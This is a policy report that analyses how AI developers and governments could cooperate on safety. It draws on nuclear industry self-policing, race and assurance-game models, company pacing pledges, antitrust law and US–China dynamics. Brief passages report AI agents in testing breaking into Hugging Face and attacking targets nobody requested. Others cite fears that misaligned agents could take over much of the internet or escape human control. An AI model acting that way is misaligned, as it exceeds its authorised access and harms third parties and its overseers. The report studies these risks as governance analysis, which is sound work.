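The cause of the improvement is much harder to establish. After Three Mile Island, the NRC inspected plants more often and ordered better training and control rooms, just as INPO was starting its own inspections. Every company joined INPO and the NRC regulated all of them, so no group of similar American plants had one without the other. David and colleagues describe the safety campaign as "NRC-led". *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a sudden and permanent tightening of government regulation.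 Taylor and Wolak give INPO more credit, but also mention mergers that put more plants under experienced operators and new pricing rules that rewarded owners for running their reactors more.

INPO probably helped, since it trained operators and spread good practice in ways the NRC could not easily have ordered. But both bodies missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently, and has asked whether a body that depends on the industry's money can be impartial.

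### What made cooperation easier

In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania could teach one in Michigan to run its reactor better without losing customers. State regulators set most of the utilities' prices, so a company could not make an enormous profit by cutting corners. INPO survived when many states later opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition. Electricity is the same whoever makes it, and no company could use a better reactor to drive the others out of business.

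The companies also ran a few reactor types at fixed sites, so an inspector from one plant could usually understand another. An accident at one plant could ruin the reputation of all the companies. The NRC could close a plant whose owner ignored its peers, and the threat of stricter regulation gave the other companies a reason to keep their self-policing credible.

Industry self-policing has a weaker record elsewhere. The chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found no sign that its American members were improving faster than other chemical companies. At that time, the programme did not yet require outside inspections. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the commission that investigated it urged oil companies to create a safety institute independent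 of their lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the companies created one within that group.

Some of the conditions that helped INPO are now changing. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups with their own designs, and some see INPO as more bureaucracy. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is weaker for companies that have not joined INPO, which is responsible for much of this culture. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide which reactors to cover and at what price, which may yet persuade these companies to join.

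### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout argues that governments could create something similar for AI by requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual insurer they own. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. His main reason is that a disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them. Each therefore has an interest in the others' safety but is tempted to leave the safety spending to them. A mutual would give them a common inspector. It could also pay for safety research that no company would fund alone because its rivals would also benefit.

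Suppose five developers own a mutual insurer, and one is considering a shortcut that would save it $50 million a year but raise the annual chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The shortcut would add $200 million a year to expected losses. If all five pay the same premium, the company that takes the shortcut bears only $40 million of this and comes out $10 million ahead. The other four lose $40 million each, so they have a reason to pay for inspectors and to charge the company the full $200 million, which will lead it to abandon the shortcut.

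Nuclear history gives this argument some support. American Nuclear Insurers, an ordinary insurer, already covered the companies' liability when the accident happened in 1979, before INPO existed. Since 1975, federal law had also made every operator liable for part of the cost of a disaster at any other plant, payable only after the disaster. Trout notes that the companies began to police one another seriously only after they had suffered a major accident and started paying into a mutual insurer. But the accident and the mutual insurer came at almost the same time. If the accident mattered more than the premiums, a mandate might not make AI developers police one another until they have had a disaster of their own.

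The comparison is weakest where AI developers compete. If the shortcut in the example above also raised the company's chance of winning a $100 billion market by one percentage point, it would be worth another $1 billion a year, and a $200 million premium would no longer deter the company. Trout himself describes the industry as racing for market share, and thinks the race leads companies to neglect catastrophic risks. If the law required insurance, a mutual could force a reckless member to stop by refusing to insure it. But the other owners would then decide whether a competitor could stay in business. They might shut out a safe rival, or go easy on one another so that none had to slow down.

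Rivalry would also make inspections harder. An engineer on loan from one AI developer to inspect another could take home the methods that gave the rival its lead. Michael Bromwich, who regulated offshore drilling for the federal government after the 2010 spill, similarly warned that, in an INPO for oil, companies might be reluctant to share confidential technical information. A mutual could rely on permanent inspectors instead, but it would have to outbid the developers for scarce experts, and its staff would have to keep up with systems that change much faster than reactors do.

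Shared reputation may also be a weaker incentive in AI. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, which politicians considered too important to shut down after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks therefore had less reason to police one another. Trout acknowledges that American governments increasingly see AI as essential to the economy and national security. If they would rescue the industry after a disaster, developers have less reason to worry about one another's carelessness.

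A national mandate would not bind foreign developers, but fear for a shared reputation can lead companies in different countries to cooperate. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to review one another's plants, although no common insurer or regulator backed it. The company that ran the Fukushima plant was a member, and membership did not prevent the 2011 accident there.

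## AI companies and the shared cost of safety

Unlike a nuclear power company, an AI developer that spends an extra month on safety may lose its lead to a rival. Theorists were studying this conflict between safety and speed more than a decade before the companies proposed in 2026 to slow down together.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

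A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting precautions when the two effects balance:

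$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own recklessness, while cutting a corner still gives it the same advantage.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, meaning skill can add twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution.

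| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge does harm here because it lets a team work out when a risk is worth taking. If everyone's skill is public, the second-best team knows exactly how far behind it is, and the leader has to cut precautions until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. That happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, so the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten. With a lead of 1 and the same enmity, the leader could be completely safe.

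Adding teams can, however, lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams take risks and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. If μ is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Making every team's skill public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, when skill matters little and enmity is low.

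The model by Armstrong and colleagues has a single race with one finish, and the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Information about a rival's progress might tempt a company to cut corners on safety if the two have no agreement, but the company would need the same information to check that the rival was keeping one. The model covers only the temptation to cut corners.

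### Five things that make cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when companies would be careful despite competing with each other. They listed five factors that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss from being betrayed, a small gain from betraying others, and a large shared harm if nobody cooperates.

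An invented example shows how the factors work together. Two companies each decide whether to finish their safety tests before releasing a model or to rush the release. If both finish, each gets 10 points, and if both rush, each gets 4. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will finish with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from finishing and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from rushing. Finishing is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

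| What changes | New payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 67% |
| Larger shared gain | Both careful: 12 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Smaller loss from being betrayed | Careful alone: 2 instead of 0 | 50% |
| Smaller gain from betraying | Rushing alone: 6 instead of 8 | 50% |
| Larger shared harm | Both rush: 2 instead of 4 | 50% |

Trust in this example is *p*. Enough of it makes being careful the better choice, because the game is an assurance game. If rushing past a careful rival were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and rushing would be the better choice however much trust there was.

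Which of the two games AI developers are playing therefore depends mostly on how much a company gains by getting ahead. Askell and colleagues thought the problem is worse when the frontrunners are close, because a small burst of speed can change who leads. They also argued that drug companies, which profit from being first too, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and informed customers make them pay for much of the harm they cause. Those pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

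They admitted that the advantage of being first might turn out to be small, and that a race without a finish line gives companies many chances to reward and punish one another. But if progress becomes very fast, companies may have few of those chances left, and the race becomes more like a game they play only once.

### What companies share, and what they hold back

AI companies can share some safety research without losing the use of it. If one company publishes a way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method too. Paying for such research still raises the cost-sharing problem from the start of the report, but any company may find the research worth doing for its own models. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research, and its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats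 and weaknesses in their models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results.

Publishing an incident report is somewhat riskier for a company than publishing research, because the report can embarrass the company or help somebody sue it. But incident reports are also more useful to rivals than most research papers, because they describe something that went wrong in practice.

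Unlike publishing a paper, delaying makes a company lose ground to its rivals, but only if they don't delay too. Suppose a company is twelve weeks ahead and stops for six. If its rivals also stop for six weeks, it is still twelve weeks ahead. If they don't stop, it loses half its lead.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because, it said, the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. A company that withholds a model loses sales, but it can still use the model for its own research, so it may keep its entire technical lead. It would give up more of that lead by promising not to use a new model for research, and outsiders would find that promise much harder to check than a withheld release.

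Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In Olson's terms, better staff are a private benefit to the company that pays for safety.

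Amodei concedes that the recruiting method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that even the best current practice is badly inadequate, so spreading it does not justify a race to superintelligence. He also suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. The method seems likely to work better for practices like publishing research than for long delays, because a company that falls far enough behind will find it harder to attract people for any reason.

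### Promises with an exit

The large developers publish safety frameworks that list the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several of these frameworks let the company relax a precaution if its rivals don't take it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the other developer.

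The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended some of its measures for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic went further in February 2026, replacing an earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if only careful companies pause, careless ones will set the pace.

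These clauses have some merit. A company loses less by making a promise if it can loosen it when rivals break theirs, and this smaller loss is one of the five factors. A rival also gains less from carelessness if it knows others will match it. The repeated games described earlier depend on this kind of reciprocity.

With several companies, though, one careless developer can free all the others from their promises. If four companies have strong safeguards and a fifth releases a dangerous model without any, each of the four may weaken its own, as long as they stay stronger than the fifth company's. OpenAI's condition would still hold it to that standard, but the standard might be very low. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the facts justify doing so.

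In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Askell and colleagues cited this promise as a way to avoid a harmful race. Keeping it would require OpenAI to give up a great deal, and OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies. The leading developers have continued to compete with one another.

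### From an open letter to a delay

Semafor reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said its models now wrote 80 per cent of its code and that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, would never agree to one. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few days earlier, according to the same article.

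Employees of the rival companies then made the proposal too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of 28 July that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask the companies to stop. This request makes sense if the companies are in an assurance game.

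Around the same time, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some temporary slowdowns followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

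In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan published on the weekend of 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that equally misaligned but more capable agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought that spending an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

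His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

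The order is good because the first step, placing third-party evaluators inside a company, provides the verification that the second and third steps need. A company can also admit these evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Using a third party avoids the risks of borrowing inspectors from rivals, which is the nuclear industry's practice.

According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably. Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. The prediction about Musk was therefore wrong in one respect, although praising a slowdown required nothing of him and he had not yet slowed anything down. An antitrust suit on 18 September then brought competition law into the dispute.

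On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will matter a lot, because auditors have a reason to be lenient with companies that choose and pay them. Still, because all six companies face the same deadline, none has to act before the others.

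On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the reasons were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause alone nine months earlier, but it was now doing so briefly.

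The company also began an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of delaying one large training run at a company by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the real effect is slightly larger. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

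Waiting periods do more, and Amodei has proposed a legally required one of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a much stronger new model to help build the next. Gould and Bostock's (2026) estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* use the same underlying model, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
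|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures are all far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks even that would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He also prefers limits on the computing power companies use for research over case-by-case judgments about whether a model is safe.

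Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He had first put the lower speed at 50, but raised it after reading about the 14 days.

By these estimates, then, the delay offers almost no protection against a disaster. Its value as a signal is harder to judge. A company that gives up six weeks on its own provides some evidence that it would keep a larger agreement, which raises *p* in the example above. But the strength of that evidence depends on how much the company sacrifices. If the delay really sets Anthropic back by only a couple of days of progress, a company that intended to cheat later could accept the same delay. The estimate covers only the arrival of dangerous capabilities, however, and a new model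 that reaches customers six weeks late may lose a good deal of business.

### What would a limit measure?

A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards before each increase. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman described a limit that moves as confidence in safety grows.

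A limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure means a better model. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

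On 4 December Anthropic answered with its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of the company, offered to work on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it easily, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity doesn't reflect this second stage of training at all, though it is where a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave well.

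A company could stop pretraining just short of a perplexity limit and put the computing power it saved into reinforcement learning. The 1972 missile agreement left a similar gap because it limited launchers but not warheads. Perplexity is convenient to limit because every developer already calculates it, but it is harder to check than the number of missile launchers. Outsiders can learn a model's perplexity only if the company reports it truthfully or lets an evaluator measure it.

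The exchange was a small success for reciprocity. One company disclosed information its competitors would want, and within weeks a rival did the same, with no authority forcing it to. In the race model, such knowledge could make a close race more dangerous. The knowledge is worth having only if the companies then reach an agreement that the figures can help verify.

### Who benefits from a slowdown?

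In his November essay, Amodei also outlined a federal law for frontier AI that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. The law would also let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

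Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that an established company is asking for rules that will hurt its competitors more than itself. Compliance costs can easily have that effect. If testing and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million would spend half of its revenue.

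Karpf raised a related objection in September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure was producing a race to the bottom, and called the existing situation "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A general slowdown tends to keep competitors in their current positions, which benefits the leader most.

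The plan only partly fits the charge. A waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities would most restrict whoever trains the strongest model, while a company that is catching up might not have to wait. Amodei also wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. A firm seeking protection would normally want a single federal rule that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. The critics have a stronger case against evaluators and mandatory tests, whose cost would burden small developers most unless the law exempted them.

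A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good. DuPont probably supported limits on CFCs partly out of self-interest, and the limits still worked. But because the leading company's motives may be self-interested, someone else should write the rules.

### Does competition law allow it?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They describe how the companies could hold safety talks without an exemption until what they call real leadership arrives in Washington.

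There is a good case that antitrust law already allows AI companies to do a lot. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price-fixing, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of common technical standards. Competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt other firms. Since 1984, companies that register a joint research venture have faced ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages if they lose an antitrust case over it. Companies can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object to a plan. And each company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, because the law on agreements doesn't cover independent decisions. Pachocki proposed, as Kaplan describes it, that companies adopt common limits individually.

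The opposing case is that a joint promise to release better products later looks a lot like a cartel's promise to restrict output. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider the argument that competition was itself dangerous. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by saying the race was unsafe would be making nearly the same argument.

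AI companies could argue that the engineers restricted bidding on all work, safe or not, while a pacing agreement might restrict only models that had failed a safety test. But no company can be sure that a court would accept this distinction, and private plaintiffs can sue even if the Justice Department approves the agreement. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that nobody would have to lose by being careful, but a plaintiff would quote the phrase as evidence that the companies wanted to protect their positions.

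The law seems to permit cooperation that requires little sacrifice, such as sharing incident reports or agreeing on a common test, so companies hardly need an exemption for it. The law seems least clear about cooperation that requires more sacrifice, such as an agreed delay. Companies have a real reason to want an exemption there, and that is also where the collective action problem is hardest. A broad exemption would be a bad solution because it would let the same few companies discuss prices, customers and wages in the name of safety. A narrower one could cover only limits that a public agency had approved and could revoke. If Congress wrote the limits into law, as Amodei now proposes, the companies would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement with one another, and most of the antitrust question would disappear.

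### An authority that acts case by case

In June 2026 the US government used its authority over American AI companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which normally govern what may leave the country. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the online journal Lawfare, also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

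At least inside the United States, the government can compel AI companies to act. It took two products off the market for 19 days without waiting for a new law.

But that power did little for the collective action problem because of how the government used it. If rushing past a careful rival is worth 12 in the earlier example, trust alone can't help. As in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, a large enough fine for rushing (here, more than 4) would make both companies careful, provided each knows in advance that the rule binds the other. An order against one company, for reasons the others can't fully see, gives them no such assurance. It may even help the others, who can take the customers of the company that had to withdraw.

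A June executive order asked developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, under what it called a voluntary framework. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the framework as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Amodei's proposed law would give the government similar power to block a model but require a defined procedure, to avoid what he called "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland also supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring these risks is so poor.

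U.S. states have some authority as well. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, far less than a lead in AI is worth. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can include a clause that allows it to loosen a safeguard when rivals don't match it. It would then still comply with the law when it used the clause.

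The White House accord comes closer to a common rule because it gives several rivals the same tasks and dates. It is voluntary, but after June the companies have reason to wonder what would happen if they ignored it. Nuclear companies policed one another under a similar threat. So far, the accord's commitments concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls, none of which requires a company to give up any of its lead.

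Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could start with a domestic limit and extend it abroad later. They think Chinese companies would also slow down somewhat, because those companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. But Amodei estimates that American companies are only 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American rule that bound every domestic developer equally could therefore remove their fear of one another but still be hard to maintain for longer than that lead.

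## The United States and China on advanced AI

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would last only as long as both governments would rather keep it than race ahead. Their choice would depend largely on how dangerous they think the race is.

### Three games in one

Suppose each country can either race to build a very powerful AI or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 40 from slower progress. Racing also brings a chance *p* of a catastrophe, such as an AI that nobody can control, which leaves both countries at −200.

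Two equally capable racers each win half the time, so each can expect

$$50(1-p)-200p = 50-250p$$

A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 100 − 300*p*. The rival that holds back gains nothing but still suffers any catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −200*p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
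| 2% | 40 | 94 | 45 | −4 |
| 10% | 40 | 70 | 25 | −20 |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | −25 | −60 |

When *p* is below 4 per cent, both countries would rather race each other than hold back together, so they have nothing to negotiate. Between 4 and 20 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from joint restraint but each would gain more by racing alone. Above 20 per cent they are in an assurance game, because each would rather hold back if the other does but would still race if it expected the other to race.

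Nobody has measured *p*, so the outcome depends on what the two governments believe it is. If Washington puts it at 2 per cent and Beijing at 30 per cent, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing then does better to race as well, even though it thinks the race is a serious mistake. Good evidence about the danger could change this without a treaty, if both governments accepted that evidence.

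An assurance game still requires trust. With *p* at 30 per cent, a government should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 54 per cent likely to do the same. With *p* at 25 per cent, that threshold rises to 71 per cent.

These figures assume that *p* is the same whether one country races or two, which is probably wrong. Competition tempts both sides to cut precautions, as the race model in the previous section showed. Suppose a lone racer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and two racers have a 30 per cent chance. Racing alone is still worth 70, but racing against a determined rival is worth −25, slightly worse than the −20 from letting it win. Game theorists call this chicken. Each side then benefits from convincing the other that it will race no matter what, so a country that declares it intends to win may be bargaining as much as saying what it believes.

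Scoring a loss as zero is also open to question, since a government might see domination by its rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing is scored at −200 too, racing each other is worse than joint restraint at every value of *p*, so the two sides always have something to negotiate. But the trust needed when *p* is 30 per cent rises from 54 to 78 per cent, because being betrayed is now worse.

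### Staying ahead and negotiating later

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to take the lead in AI before they negotiate with their rivals. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, deny chips to its adversaries, and "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes that phrase with alarm. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its remaining rivals preferred a deal to a contest they could not win. In a January 2025 essay, he argued that chip controls could decide whether the United States alone had the most powerful AI or shared that position with China. His 2026 pacing plan also puts talks with authoritarian governments last.

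One argument for this approach is that a country a year ahead can spend six months on safety precautions and still be first, whereas a country a week ahead can't. A lead could also persuade the other side to negotiate. If the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race in the example above, China can expect only 20 − 220*p* from racing, which is less than the 40 it would get from joint restraint, however safe the race is.

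But the same lead makes the United States less willing to stop. It can now expect 80 − 280*p* from racing, so it prefers the race to joint restraint whenever *p* is below about 14 per cent, up from 4 per cent before. American officials had a similar reason to reject compromise over the Baruch Plan, since they expected their atomic monopoly to last. Amodei's strategy of negotiating from strength therefore depends on a government that is prepared to stop while it is winning.

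The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them again, and in December of that year Donald Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and guessed that these companies were many years behind.

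If Bessent is right about the gap, the controls are keeping China behind for now. They also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, although Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Chips designed and made in China don't pass through American, Taiwanese or Dutch companies, so foreigners will have trouble counting them. The controls may therefore make a later agreement harder to check.

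### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence, but argue for three reasons that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. One is that the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care above all about survival.

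1. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. China or Russia would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack it before it was finished.
2. An AI that could defeat every army would be just as dangerous if its makers lost control of it. To give one state a decisive lead, its abilities would also have to grow very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.
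3. Whoever controlled such an AI could overpower the rest of their own country too. An American victory might therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect.

They see only three ways to avoid the first danger. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would reveal it. Or rivals might hold back from attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to spare time for safety. Espionage doesn't help either, because if China can steal the work, the United States gains no lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

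They conclude that the two countries are in what they call a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. These payoffs make cooperation look easier than their argument can establish, because the argument doesn't show that a state racing alone would gain so little.

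In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, and it considers that outcome equally bad. The United States will choose to build, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. But even an imperfect agreement would reverse that choice if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

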